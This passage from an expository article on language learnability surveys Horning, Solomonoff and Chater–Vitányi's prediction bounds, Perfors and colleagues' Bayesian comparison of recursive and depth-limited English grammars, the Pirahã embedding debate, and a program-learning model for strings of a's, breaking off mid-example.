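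Huybregts's stronger objection is that random algorithms presuppose a brain that can run algorithms. Piantadosi and Fedorenko assume this ability, so their argument could at most explain why a species that already had it came to use an infinite language.

They also acknowledge that their result concerns only the number of strings, many of which may be useless. This is a serious limitation, because a program that accepts every string is among the shortest. Much of the probability that Theorem 2 gives to infinite languages may therefore belong to languages in which any sequence of sounds is a sentence. Communication requires signals that listeners can interpret, and a prior restricted to languages with such signals could give very different odds that a language is infinite.

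For Huybregts, interpretation is also the reason to study structures instead of sets of strings. "John knows a sharper lawyer than Bill" can mean that the lawyer is sharper than Bill or sharper than the lawyer Bill knows, while "John knows a lawyer who is sharper than Bill" has only the first meaning. Two grammars could accept exactly these strings but assign them different meanings, and Theorem 2 would apply to both grammars in the same way.

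## A learner that considers every computable source of sentences

The programs in Piantadosi and Fedorenko's model only accept or reject strings, so they don't assign a likelihood to a random sample. If each hypothesis also assigns a probability to every string, a learner can treat the absence of long strings as evidence. Such learners can handle finite and infinite languages together, a combination that no learner can handle under the assumptions of Gold's theorem.

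### Random examples in place of arbitrary texts

Horning (1969) proved an early result of this kind in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*. The candidates are context-free grammars with a probability for each rule and only one way to derive each string. They form an infinite list, and the learner knows the prior probability of each. One of them generates the examples, each drawn independently.

Horning rejected the rule of taking the simplest grammar that fits, because it can never infer some finite languages. His learner scores each grammar by its prior times its likelihood. It doesn't have to score the whole list:

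1. Find the first grammar that can produce every string so far, and compute its score.
2. Find a point on the list after which every prior is lower than that score.
3. Choose the grammar with the highest score before that point.

A likelihood is at most 1, so a grammar's score never exceeds its prior, and no later grammar can have the best score. As the sample grows, the probability that the learner chooses the correct grammar approaches 1. (If several grammars define the same distribution over strings, the correct one is the one with the highest prior.) Poorly chosen priors delay this convergence but do not prevent it, as long as the correct grammar's prior is above zero.

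In the proof, Horning sets aside all but finitely many of the wrong grammars. Those he sets aside have a tiny total prior, and examples from the true grammar do not raise their odds on average. For each remaining rival Q, he compares its probabilities with those of the true grammar P:

```
R = sum over all strings x of √(P(x) × Q(x))
```

R is 1 if the two grammars give every string the same probability, and less than 1 otherwise. After k examples, the square root of the likelihood ratio in favour of Q has an expected value of R^k, which shrinks to zero when R is less than 1. If P allows at most ten a's and Q is the unlimited rule with stopping probability 1/2, R is about 0.9995. The learner therefore comes to favour P over the unlimited rule, but only after thousands of strings.

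Horning illustrates the scoring with ten strings, including b, aba and bbaba, that all have an even number of a's. A grammar that generates all such strings takes 23 bits to state, and encoding the sample with it takes about 51 more. A grammar that generates all strings of a's and b's takes only 15 bits, but the sample then takes 64. The total is about five bits lower for the even-number grammar, which makes it about 39 times as probable. None of the ten strings has more than five symbols, although the even-number grammar produces a longer string 13% of the time. The absence of longer strings is only two bits of evidence for a limit of five symbols, and stating that limit takes eight bits in the code used earlier for strings of a's.

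The method is slow. Even for a grammar this small, Horning's learner has to consider hundreds or thousands of others that are no more complex, of which only about 20 fit the sample. For grammars two or three times as complex, it has to consider a million or a billion.

### What the learner has to know about the probabilities

A source whose probabilities are unrestricted can make long strings arbitrarily rare, so random sampling alone is not enough. Angluin showed in 1988 that if the learner must succeed with probability one, whatever probabilities the source gives to the strings of its language, it can identify only the classes that it could identify from every text.

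Angluin's positive result is that a learner can identify the language with probability one if it has a list of possible distributions and can compute their probabilities to any desired accuracy. The list may include sources whose long strings are extremely rare, but the learner takes correspondingly longer to identify those sources. Because the list is fixed in advance, nobody can design a new distribution to mislead the learner at ever larger sample sizes. Horning's grammars meet this condition because each comes with its own probabilities.

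Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, assume less. Their learner needs only a procedure that computes a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. The learner uses this bound to decide how long to wait for a missing string.

Suppose the learner knows that a string of n a's has a probability of at least 2^(−n) if the language allows it. After m draws, the chance of having missed a string of probability p is at most exp(−pm), which is less than 1/m² once pm exceeds 2 ln m. The learner checks whether pm exceeds 2 ln m for the string one a longer than the longest seen so far, using that string's minimum probability as p. If it does, the learner guesses that the longest string seen is the limit. Otherwise, it guesses that there is no limit. If there is no limit, the chances of a wrong guess add up to a finite number over all sample sizes,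 so with probability one the learner makes only finitely many wrong guesses. If the limit is ten, the string of eleven a's meets the condition after about 44,000 draws, and the learner then keeps the correct limit.

*Identification of Probabilities* (2017) extends such results from languages to probability distributions. For a broad class of computable distributions, an algorithm almost surely identifies the correct one from independent draws. For a large class of sequences whose parts depend on one another, an algorithm can find a computable source for which the sequence is typical, but more than one source may fit. Sentences in real speech depend on one another, so there may be no single correct source for a learner to find, though the learner can still predict what comes next.

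### Solomonoff's predictor

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff developed a method of prediction that considers every computable source. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, apply it to speech. They model a source as a program that receives random coin flips and writes text that it cannot erase. The coin flips account for chance, and the program accounts for the grammar and every other regularity. Sentences can depend on earlier ones, and the speaker can switch languages. They assume only that some such program could produce the speech.

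Let μ(x) be the probability that the true source's output begins with the text x. The learner does not know μ, so it uses a mixture of all computable sources instead. In this mixture, λ(x) is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when coin flips also determine the program:

```
λ(x) = sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all inputs p that produce x
```

Here l(p) is the length of the input in bits, and each input is counted only once, without the flips that follow it. Chater and Vitányi compare this with a monkey typing at random. Every text of a given length is equally probable if the monkey uses a typewriter, but if it types programs into a computer, texts with a pattern are far more probable because short programs can produce them.

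To predict the next symbol, the learner compares the probability of the longer text with that of the text so far:

```
λ(0 | x) = λ(x0) / λ(x)
```

Some random programs stop writing symbols, and no procedure can filter them all out. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1.

Chater and Vitányi give an example that amounts to a length limit. After a million repetitions of 10, the sequence may keep alternating forever or turn into endless 0s. The learner gives the second continuation less weight because the program that generates it has to specify when the alternation stops.

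### The prediction theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the mixture's total error is finite for every computable source. Let s(n) be the expected squared difference between the mixture's probability that the nth symbol is 0 and the true probability. Then

```
s(1) + s(2) + s(3) + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ)
```

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source. If K(μ) is 1,000, the total squared error over an endless text is at most about 347. On average, the learner's probability is therefore wrong by more than 0.1 at no more than about 34,700 symbols, however long the text is.

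The key step in the proof is that the mixture is never worse than the truth by more than a fixed factor:

```
λ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)
```

With probability 2^(−K(μ)), the first coin flips spell out the shortest program for the true source. The universal computer then simulates that source, so it produces x with probability μ(x). Other programs that produce x can only increase λ(x).

A code based on the mixture therefore needs at most K(μ) more bits than a code based on the true source, for a text of any length. The expected total of extra bits is the sum of the expected extra bits at each symbol, so that sum is also at most K(μ). At each symbol, the squared error is at most ln 2 / 2 times the expected extra bits. Summing this bound over all symbols gives the theorem.

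### How much probability goes to ungrammatical continuations

Good prediction does not obviously imply good judgement of grammar, because a learner might predict common sentences well and still allow many wrong ones. Chater and Vitányi therefore worked out how much probability the learner gives to wrong continuations. Let Δ(j) be the expected probability that it gives to ungrammatical continuations at the jth word. Their overgeneralisation theorem is

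```
Δ(1) + Δ(2) + Δ(3) + … ≤ K(μ) / log2 e ≈ 0.69 K(μ)
```

The proof again counts extra bits. Suppose the learner gives probability Δ to words that cannot come next, leaving 1 − Δ for the words that can. It wastes the fewest bits if it divides this remainder in the correct proportions, which makes each possible word 1 − Δ times as probable as it should be. Encoding the next word then takes log2(1/(1−Δ)) extra bits, which is at least Δ × log2 e. The extra bits for the whole text add up to at most K(μ), so the values of Δ add up to at most K(μ) / log2 e.

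Chater and Vitányi's manuscript and the later review by Hsu and colleagues print ln 2 instead of log2 e in the theorem. That would make the bound about 1.44 K(μ), but the derivation gives the lower figure.

A companion theorem covers the opposite mistake. The mixture never gives a possible continuation zero probability, but it might make one far too improbable. The expected number of words whose probability it underestimates by a factor of f or more is at most

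```
K(μ) / log2(f/e)
```

When the learner underestimates a word's probability by a factor of f or more, where f is larger than e (about 2.718), that word takes at least log2 f extra bits to encode. Savings on other words can offset only log2 e of those bits. For a source of 1,000 bits, on average, the learner underestimates no more than about 192 words by a factor of 100 or more. A learner that wrongly favours a length limit underestimates longer strings in this way, so it cannot do so indefinitely.

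Chater and Vitányi use these results against an argument that constraints on grammar must be innate. English allows "Who do you think will win" but not "Who do you think that will win". Crain and Lillo-Martin argued in a 1999 textbook that children must be born with the constraint behind this difference, because it serves only to rule sentences out. But a learner that kept giving "that will win" a substantial probability in such questions would waste bits indefinitely, which the theorem excludes. Positive data are therefore enough in principle to learn the constraint, though the theorem does not give the amount needed.

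The mixture can also produce speech. Chater and Vitányi cite a theorem that, for any fixed continuation, the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true one tends to 1 as the learner hears more, provided the true probability does not shrink towards zero. The learner's sentences eventually become indistinguishable from those of other speakers. Hsu and colleagues apply the prediction theorem to pairs of sentences and meanings, so a learner with enough pairs can translate sentences into meanings and meanings into sentences.

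### The total spent on over-long strings

The overgeneralisation theorem bounds all kinds of ungrammatical prediction combined. To isolate the part that comes from a missing length limit, suppose that the learner knows the rest of the grammar and that the length limit takes D extra bits to state. Hsu and colleagues note that the results hold for whole sentences as well as words, so each string of a's can count as one unit.

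For each string it hears, a learner that uses the unlimited rule gives a probability of e, the tail probability, to strings beyond the limit. It adopts the limit after about 0.69 D/e strings. By then it has spent

```
e × 0.69 D/e = 0.69 D
```

on over-long strings in total. The tail probability cancels out, leaving the same constant as in the theorem. A learner that averages the two hypotheses spends almost exactly the same total, ln(1 + 2^D), though a small part of it comes after the break-even point.

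| Limit | Cost D | Total spent on over-long strings | Strings heard before break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 6.9 | about 7,100 |
| 20 | 12 bits | 8.3 | about 8.7 million |
| 1,000 | 22 bits | 15 | more than 10^302 |

If the learner said one string of its own after each string it heard, it would say about seven overlong strings before adopting a length limit of ten. With a limit of 1,000, it would say about fifteen, but they would be spread over so many strings that nobody would ever hear one.

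The learner can therefore be wrong about infinitely many strings while its predictions are nearly right. Until it adopts a limit of twenty, it allows every longer string of a's, but these strings together have a probability of less than one in a million. Solomonoff's full mixture never rules out any string, because some program always produces it. Even after the data show a clear limit, it still gives a little probability to infinitely many longer strings. The theorem guarantees only that these probabilities have a finite sum over the whole text.

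### Prediction compared with identification

Gold's learner has to name exactly the right language, so it would fail if it never stopped allowing those strings. Chater and Vitányi consider this standard too strict for people. Two speakers who differ over one grammatical rule disagree about infinitely many sentences, but they can still talk to each other. A disagreement over a sentence of ten billion words hardly affects the learner's score. Chater and Vitányi's standard suits a theory of how people learn to speak, but a learner can meet it without settling whether sentences have a maximum length.

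Gold's learner has to succeed on every text, even if the strings come in a misleading order. Solomonoff's theorem concerns the average error, with each possible text weighted by its probability under the true source, so his learner may do badly on texts that the source would almost never produce.

The prediction theorem covers every computable process for ordering a text, not just independent draws. Gold's positive result for texts in a regular order fails when any computable process may determine the order. Suppose that a text presents ever longer strings of a's after ever longer waits, on a schedule that a program can compute. The predictor's total error on this text is finite because a program of finite length produces the text. The predictor only has to learn when the next longer string is due, not decide whether the series will ever end.

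Because the text must come from a source with definite probabilities, the absence of a form can count as evidence against it. Chater and Vitányi give the example of a child who has heard "went" many times but never "goed". If "goed" were also correct, the child would very probably have heard it by now. The child could not draw this conclusion in Gold's setting, where "goed" might first appear after a billion uses of "went". The inference also depends on expecting that a verb usually has only one past tense. Some verbs have two, as "dive" does in American English ("dived" and "dove"), so the missing form is strong evidence but not proof.

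### Uncomputable predictions and missing timetables

Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that no program can compute λ exactly, although programs can approximate it. They say their theorems concern how much information the data contain and don't establish whether a child could extract it. They call it an open problem whether computable approximations might do almost as well or might learn very little. They consider minimum description length a promising approximation because Vitányi and Li proved that it predicts successfully under certain conditions. Horning's learner avoids the problem of computability by considering only one class of grammars, but the number of grammars it has to check still grows exponentially with their complexity.

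The bounds also limit only the total error, not the number of strings over which it accumulates, which can be 7,100 or 10^302. Chater and Vitányi cite an estimate by Solomonoff that the expected squared error at the nth symbol falls faster than 1/(n log n), but a finite total guarantees this only as a long-run tendency. A source that changes its pattern after 10^100 symbols has a short program, but the learner may make a large error when the pattern changes. Chater and Vitányi reply that arguments for innate grammar usually claim that no amount of positive data would be enough, and a result about unlimited data does answer that claim.

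Another difficulty is that K(μ) depends on the programming language. Chater and Vitányi reply that enough data will outweigh the effect of this choice, and that some linguistic notations differ only modestly. They estimate that a few hundred bits, or at most a few thousand, can describe the basic machinery of phrase structure grammar or of several alternatives. Hsu and colleagues add that people presumably share a mental code, which should suit human languages because those languages have passed through generations of learners who used it.

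A thousand bits is small compared with a complete grammar of English but large compared with a length limit. If a notation needed 1,000 more bits to state a limit of ten, the learner would need about 717,000 strings of a's instead of 7,100. The prediction theorem would still hold in that notation, with a larger K(μ).

The overgeneralisation theorem also assumes that speakers make no mistakes. If they occasionally exceed a limit of ten by accident, the true source gives longer strings some probability. The predictor will learn how often such strings occur, but it cannot tell from frequency alone whether they are slips or rare sentences of the language.

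## English speech to children: recursive against depth-limited grammars

A guarantee about unlimited data does not determine which grammar a real sample of speech supports. In *How recursive is language?* (2010), Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues examined this question for one kind of recursion in English, noun phrases that contain relative clauses. "The cat that the dog chased eats" has one relative clause. "The cat that the dog that the boy petted chased eats" has a second clause inside the first, and people already find it hard to follow. A grammar that allowed at most two nested relative clauses would therefore cover nearly everything a child hears.

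This comparison uses the same recordings of adults talking to Adam as the comparison of seven grammars, and again represents each sentence as a sequence of parts of speech. The 21,671 sentences contain only 2,336 different sequences, or sentence types, and the likelihood counts each type once, no matter how often adults used it.

### Three grammars for the same sentences

All three grammars accept every sentence in the corpus and differ only in their rules for noun phrases. In the simplified rules below, NP is a noun phrase, CP is a relative clause, and NN is a simple noun phrase such as "the cat" or "she".

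```
recursive:      NP → NP CP | NN

depth-limited:  NP → N2 CP | NN CP | NN
                N2 → NN CP | NN

mixed:          NP → NP CP | NN CP | NN
```

The recursive grammar can apply its first rule repeatedly. The depth-limited grammar replaces this rule with separate rules for each level, which allow at most two relative clauses. The mixed grammar keeps the recursive rule and adds a non-recursive copy of it, NP → NN CP, for the common case of a single clause. The full recursive grammar has 100 rules, and the full mixed grammar has 126.

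Even the depth-limited grammar generates an infinite language, because all three grammars contain the rule N → adj N, which can put any number of adjectives in front of a noun. The comparison therefore tests a limit on one construction, not on sentence length.

| Grammar | Log prior | Log likelihood | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | −1,085 | −26,375 | −27,460 |
| Depth-limited | −1,471 | −25,813 | −27,284 |
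| Mixed | −1,394 | −25,827 | −27,221 |

These are natural logarithms, so a difference of 63 makes the mixed grammar e^63 (about 2 × 10^27) times as probable as the depth-limited one. The depth-limited grammar is e^176 times as probable as the purely recursive one.

Chomsky's simplicity argument correctly predicts the order of the priors, but the simplest grammar ranks last overall. It gains 386 points over the depth-limited grammar in the prior but loses 562 in likelihood because it gives too much probability to nested phrases that never occur.

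The mixed grammar loses far less likelihood, scoring only 14 points below the depth-limited grammar, and its prior is 77 points better. If the depth-limited grammar kept gaining on it at the same rate, it would need 5.5 times as many sentence types, or about 12,800, to offset its worse prior, and none of them could contain a third nested clause. This estimate is rough because new types might also require new rules.

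### How the mixed grammar stays infinite

A probabilistic context-free grammar gives each rule a fixed probability, which applies wherever the rule's symbol appears. If the grammar has only one rule for adding a clause, a second clause is as likely to follow the first as the first was to appear. If one noun phrase in ten has a relative clause, the recursive grammar predicts that one in a hundred has at least two.

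The mixed grammar can divide the 10% between its two rules. If it uses the non-recursive copy 9% of the time and the recursive rule 1% of the time, a tenth of noun phrases still have a clause, but further clauses become much rarer.

| Clauses in the noun phrase | Recursive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 10% |
| At least two | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The mixed grammar still allows every depth, so its language is infinite. But it gives deep nesting very little probability, which also makes a limit harder to detect. If a limit of two clauses takes ten bits to state, the break-even formula gives about 6,900 noun phrases against the recursive grammar in this example and about 690,000 against the mixed one.

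Perfors and colleagues suggest that speakers might also handle simple sentences with non-recursive copies of recursive rules, which could partly explain why deep nesting is so rare. They do not claim that adult grammars contain these copies.

The mixed grammar's win depends on the notation. Each of its 26 extra rules lowers the log prior by about 12 points, or 17 bits. The depth-limited grammar needs still more rules to express its limit, and they make it 111 bits longer than the mixed grammar. In a notation with numerals, adding "at most two relative clauses" to the mixed grammar might take only ten bits, or 7 points. If that addition raised the log likelihood by the full 14 points, the limited version would win by about 1,000 to 1.

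### Subjects and objects

Nesting in the subject of a sentence is harder to understand than nesting in the object. "The boy petted the dog that chased the cat that eats" has two relative clauses in its object but is easy to follow. Adults speaking to Adam also used mostly pronouns and names as subjects, while their objects were often longer, as in "Butch is a little boy who plays with Bozo the clown".

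Perfors and colleagues therefore built nine more grammars, with separate rules for subject and object noun phrases. Each set of rules could be recursive, depth-limited or mixed. All nine grammars scored higher than the three that treat subjects and objects alike.

For objects, purely recursive rules did best, followed by mixed rules and then depth-limited rules. The corpus has enough nested objects for the recursive rule to fit well without a non-recursive copy. For subjects, purely recursive rules did extremely badly, depth-limited rules did somewhat better, and mixed rules did best. The best grammar is therefore recursive in both positions, with non-recursive copies only for subjects.

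The result for subjects depends on how the grammar treats fragments. Of the 21,671 sentences, 7,371 are fragments, many of them standalone noun phrases. The winning grammar above treats them as subjects. If the grammar treats them as objects instead, no subject in the corpus has a nesting depth of two or more, and the best grammars limit the depth of subjects.

Once the fragments are removed, recursion no longer saves any rules. A depth-limited grammar needs rules only for the levels that occur, so it needs no extra rules when the data contain just one level. The recursive grammar still loses some probability to deeper subjects, and nothing in the prior makes up for it. The same recordings can therefore support either an infinite or a limited set of subjects, depending on whether phrases without a verb are included.

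### Seven grammars as the corpus grows

Perfors and colleagues' comparison of seven grammars shows how the best hypothesis changes with the amount of data. The seven are a list of the observed types, a grammar that allows any order, three finite-state grammars and two context-free grammars. The smallest sample contains only the types that occur at least 500 times, and each larger sample adds rarer ones. The table gives the sum of log prior and log likelihood for the best hand-built grammar of each kind.

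| Sentence types | List | Any order | Finite-state | Context-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | **−116** | −130 | −138 | −182 |
| 37 | −764 | **−476** | −573 | −551 |
| 67 | −1,480 | **−764** | −875 | −856 |
| 268 | −7,337 | −3,338 | −2,892 | **−2,730** |
| 465 | −13,466 | −6,034 | −4,772 | **−4,649** |
| 2,336 | −85,730 | −40,365 | −27,779 | **−27,678** |

The context-free grammars score better on large samples because they need few new rules as the data grow. The smaller one expands from 17 rules for eight types to 69 for the full corpus, while the most detailed finite-state grammar expands from 17 to 389. A context-free grammar can use one set of noun-phrase rules for subjects, objects and phrases after a preposition, whereas a finite-state grammar often needs another set for each position.

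The two context-free grammars allow the same comparison between recursive and mixed rules. The larger one adds non-recursive copies of some recursive rules. It scores 282 points worse than the smaller one on 465 types but 461 points better on the full corpus, so the copies justify their extra length only when there is enough data.

On the full corpus, the list is the only one of the seven grammars that specifies a finite language. By the second sample, which has just 37 types, a grammar for an infinite language already scores better than the list. But none of the seven grammars combines a general pattern with a limit on sentence length, so their scores cannot show how well such a grammar would do.

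The results also depend on the order in which sentences are added to the sample. The eight most frequent sentence types average only 1.6 words, compared with 6.6 for all 2,336. A child does not hear all the short, common sentences first, so Perfors and colleagues also divided the recordings by Adam's age. With this division, a context-free grammar scores best from the start. On the first hour of conversation, recorded when Adam was two years and three months old, it scores −2,187, compared with −2,433 for the grammar that allows any order and −2,488 for the best finite-state grammar. The comparison assumes a learner that already knows every word's part of speech and can remember and analyse fairly complex sentences, so it does not imply that a two-year-old reaches the same conclusion in an hour.

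Some of the unseen sentences for which a general grammar reserves probability turn up later. The smaller context-free grammar for the 268 most frequent types accepts 88% of all the types in the corpus, while the list for the same sample accepts 11%. Both context-free grammars also accept questions such as "Can eagles that are alive fly?", a form that does not occur in the corpus. However, of 191 ungrammatical types that Perfors and colleagues had set aside, the smaller grammar wrongly accepts 73 and the larger one 84.

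### Hand-built grammars and repeated sentences

A Bayesian score can only rank the grammars it is given. Perfors and colleagues wrote most of theirs by hand, because no available program could reliably find the best context-free grammar for a corpus of this size. They then used a program to improve the hand-built grammars from the seven-grammar study by merging and simplifying rules. The best context-free grammar's score rose from −27,678 to −27,000 and the best finite-state grammar's from −27,779 to −27,311, so the context-free grammar still scored higher.

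The size of these improvements calls for caution about the study of nested clauses. The search added 678 points to a context-free grammar that its designers had already tried to make good, while the mixed grammar leads the depth-limited one by only 63 points. That lead means odds of e^63 to 1, but a better way of writing either grammar could easily reverse it. The odds apply to these two sets of rules, not to recursion and depth limits in general.

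Counting types instead of individual sentences makes an even larger difference. When Perfors and colleagues scored the seven grammars on all 21,671 sentences, the best finite-state grammar (−135,704) did better than the best context-free grammar (−145,729). Counting every sentence gives more than nine times as much data but no new types, so the likelihood counts for more relative to the prior. This puts the context-free grammars at a disadvantage because they generalise more.

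One argument for counting types is that people probably do not build "How's it going?" from grammatical rules each time they say it, so its hundredth use provides little evidence about the rules. Perfors and colleagues tested a model in which a speaker either builds a sentence with the grammar or repeats one from memory, and the learner has to infer how many occurrences of each type came from the grammar. A context-free grammar again scored higher, at −133,659 against −133,958 for the best finite-state grammar, and changes that brought the analysis closer to counting types were more likely to improve the score. This result is provisional because there are too many ways to divide the occurrences between grammar and memory for a complete search.

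The choice between counting sentence types and counting every sentence also affects the case for limits on nesting. The depth-limited grammar gained 14 points in likelihood over the mixed grammar on 2,336 types. If it gained as much per sentence on all 21,671 sentences, the total would be 130 points, more than enough to make up the 77 points it loses in the prior. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the most common sentences are short and a mixed grammar fitted to all the sentences would assign less probability to deep nesting.

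Finally, the corpus lacks several constructions that can make English sentences longer. Perfors and colleagues removed 4,084 of the original 25,755 sentences, including those with clauses such as "John thinks that…", 845 with subordinate phrases and 634 with conjunctions. They argue that more complex sentences would only have strengthened the case for context-free grammars. But without the removed sentences, neither study tests whether English limits the repetition of "and" or "thinks that". Another 443 of the removed sentences were ungrammatical, and when these were put back, a context-free grammar still scored best, with −29,963 against −30,458.

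### How often a restriction has to matter

In *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, Hsu and Chater (2010) developed the break-even method to estimate how much data a learner needs to acquire a single restriction, which scores for whole grammars do not measure. Hsu and colleagues later applied the method to 15 English restrictions.

Suppose speakers use the form "gave money to the hospital" one time in ten and "gave the hospital money" the rest of the time. A learner that expects "donate" to behave like "give" needs 3.3 bits to record that a speaker chose "donated money to the hospital", while a learner that knows this is the only form for "donate" needs none. If the restriction takes 50 bits to state, the learner saves that many after about 15 occurrences. If "give" used both forms equally often, each occurrence would save only one bit, and the learner would need 50 occurrences.

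Hsu and colleagues count how often the constructions occur in a collection of 385 million words of American English. To convert these counts into years, they assume that a child hears about six million words a year, which makes the collection equal to about 64 years of listening. Nine tenths of it is written text, because recordings of speech to children contain too few examples of most of the constructions.

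The easiest of the 15 restrictions is the one on contracting "is", which rules out "I think it is fine where it's". The restriction on "donate" is the fourth easiest, ahead of several restrictions on more common verbs.

The second hardest restriction concerns the word "that" in questions such as "Who do you think that is meeting with the boss?". Chater and Vitányi's theorem guarantees that an ideal learner will eventually master this kind of restriction but gives no estimate of how long that takes. Hsu and Chater's estimate suggests that it takes unusually long, because the rule for when speakers may include "that" is complicated.

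The hardest restriction to learn rules out "Who do you wanna win the championships?" but allows "Who do you wanna beat in the championships?" Learning it would take an estimated 3,800 years, or about 23 billion words. The more compact code that halves all the estimates would still leave 1,900 years. Anyone who knows this restriction must therefore have used a much better code, drawn on other evidence or started with some knowledge of it.

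A limit on nesting is similarly hard to learn because it seldom makes a difference. A limit of two relative clauses saves bits only when a noun phrase already has two and could have had a third. In the mixed grammar described above, one noun phrase in a thousand meets this condition, and each one saves about 0.014 bits. If stating the limit adds ten bits to the grammar, the learner must hear about 690 such phrases to offset them, or about 690,000 noun phrases in all.

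### Pirahã

Perfors and colleagues proposed using their method to settle a dispute about Pirahã, a language spoken by about 800 people in the Amazon rainforest. In 2002, Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch had argued that recursion is the defining feature of human language. In 2005, the linguist Daniel Everett reported that Pirahã has no sentences inside sentences and a maximum sentence length. A Bayesian test would need a representative sample of Pirahã speech and at least one recursive and one non-recursive grammar.

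The sample comes from *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã* (Futrell, Stearns and colleagues, 2016). Everett and Edward Gibson were among the researchers, and Gibson had also worked on the study of nested clauses in English. The corpus consists of 17 stories with 1,149 sentences and 6,830 words. Another linguist, Steve Sheldon, collected 13 of the stories in the 1970s, and Everett collected the other four between 1980 and 2009.

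Futrell and colleagues looked for several kinds of embedding, including clauses after verbs of saying or thinking, possessors inside possessors, and phrases joined by "and" or "or". The difficulty was distinguishing embedding from two sentences placed side by side, so they counted a construction as embedding only if the grammar itself tied the parts together. In English, "John went to jail because he drove drunk" must be a single sentence, since "because he drove drunk" cannot stand alone. "John drove drunk. That's why he went to jail" expresses the same connection with two independent sentences.

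They found no unambiguous case of a sentence inside a sentence or a noun phrase inside a noun phrase. They concluded that a finite-state grammar could plausibly describe the corpus, though other analyses are possible. Their conclusion does not establish a limit on sentence length, since a finite-state machine with a single loop accepts an infinite language.

Futrell and colleagues considered the comparison that Perfors and colleagues had proposed but did not carry it out, because they judged that there were too many possible grammars to compare and that the result would depend on how each grammar treated a few ambiguous sentences. They published the corpus so that others could attempt the comparison.

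Researchers found no embedding in the 1,149 sentences of the Pirahã corpus. If the sentences were independent draws and more than one in 380 contained embedding, a sample of this size would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one case. In the recordings of speech to Adam, clauses such as "John thinks that…" occur in about one sentence in 16, a rate that would produce more than 70 in the Pirahã corpus. Pirahã speakers therefore almost certainly used such clauses less often in these stories than English speakers do with children, provided that the researchers would have recognised them.

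A rarer construction could easily be missing by chance. Perfors and colleagues cite an estimate that questions like "Can eagles that are alive fly?" make up at most 0.07% of the sentences in two collections of English speech to children. At that rate, a sample of 1,149 sentences would contain fewer than one on average, even though such questions are grammatical. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the Pirahã study make the same general point, that a negative claim is impossible to prove when the structure may be rare.

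The figure of one in 380 is also too optimistic. Sentences from the same story are not independent, and 17 stories may not represent everyday conversation. The number of sentences also depends on the analysis. The original transcriptions divided the same material into 745 sentences, with about nine words each instead of six. Everett's later analysis added some 400 breaks, and wherever a break separates two related clauses, a possible case of embedding becomes two simple sentences. With 745 sentences, the threshold rises to one in 250.

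Part of the dispute is over what "recursion" means. Some of Everett's critics replied that Hauser and his co-authors had meant repeatedly combining two elements into a larger one, which any three-word sentence requires. In that sense Pirahã is recursive, but so is a language whose sentences are limited to three words. Gibson (2024), in *Composition, not infinity*, maintains that the 2002 article equated recursion with self-embedding, the mechanism that makes many languages infinite. Only the second meaning bears on whether sentences have a maximum length.

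Asking speakers directly could provide stronger evidence than a corpus. Everett and Gibson, in *Review of Recursion Across Domains*, discuss an experiment by the linguist Uli Sauerland. One speaker made an implausible statement, such as "I have been to the stars", and a second speaker reported it. Sixteen Pirahã speakers then judged whether the second speaker had heard correctly. They accepted accurate reports more often than chance, and Sauerland concluded that they understood the reported words as an embedded sentence.

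Everett and Gibson reply that listeners can reach the same interpretation without embedding. After hearing "Malcolm is guilty. The jury knows that. The judge knows that", people can understand that the judge knows what the jury knows, even though the three sentences are grammatically separate. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a grammar with embedding from one without it. The two reviewers started from opposite expectations. Everett thinks that Pirahã lacks embedding, while Gibson thinks that it probably has it, and they describe the conclusion of their joint corpus study as mixed.

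## A program-learning model tested on 74 formal languages

Perfors and colleagues could compare only the grammars they had written. In *One model for the learning of language*, Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi describe a Bayesian learner they built that generates its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a small program that produces random strings, so it defines a language and a probability for each string. The learner receives only positive data, drawn at random from a target language. The 74 targets include 56 simple patterns, artificial languages from psychology experiments, and a small grammar of English.

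### How the learner builds and scores programs

The programs combine about twenty basic operations. Some join strings or take them apart, and others test conditions. One operation, flip(p), returns "true" with probability p. A program can also call itself or another function. Together these operations can express any computation, and none of them is specific to language.

The prior works like the one that Perfors and colleagues used for grammars, so each further operation makes a program less probable.

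The likelihood gives partial credit to programs whose output partly matches the data. Otherwise, a program that produces only a's would give the strings ab, aab and aaab probability zero, although it gets most of their symbols right. Yang and Piantadosi therefore assume that noise can delete symbols from the end of a string and then add others, each with a fixed probability. The program can then account for aab as aa plus one symbol of noise, and the learner can improve the program step by step.

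Partial credit also makes a long string weaker evidence against a length limit. A program that stops at three a's can account for aaaa as aaa plus noise, so a single aaaa makes the limit less probable but does not rule it out.

Because there are infinitely many programs, the learner can only sample them. It takes a random walk through the programs, changing part of the current one at each step. It tends to keep changes that raise the posterior but sometimes accepts one that lowers it. Five walks run in parallel and exchange programs. Some accept these worse programs more readily than others, which helps the search leave dead ends. Yang and Piantadosi ran the search on samples of one to 100,000 strings, for a total of one minute to seven days per language, and kept the 500 best programs from each walk.

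### The program for strings of a's

One line is enough to produce any number of a's:

```
F0(x) := pair(if(flip(1/3), ε, F0(ε)), a)
```

Here ε is the empty string, and pair adds a symbol to the end of a string. The program tosses a coin that lands heads one time in three. On heads, it adds an a to the empty string and returns a. On tails, it calls itself and adds an a to the result.

Producing aaa requires the coin to land tails, tails and then heads, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. The lengths therefore follow the geometric distribution from the earlier calculations, with a stopping probability of 1/3. Strings have three a's on average, and about 1.7% have more than ten. There is no longest string, since tails can always come up again.

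The basic operations include no numerals and no measure of length, so a program has to impose a limit in some other way. It can replace the call to itself with its input, x, and use a second line to fix the number of calls:

```
F0(x) := pair(if(flip(1/3), ε, x), a)
F1(x) := F0(F0(F0(ε)))
```

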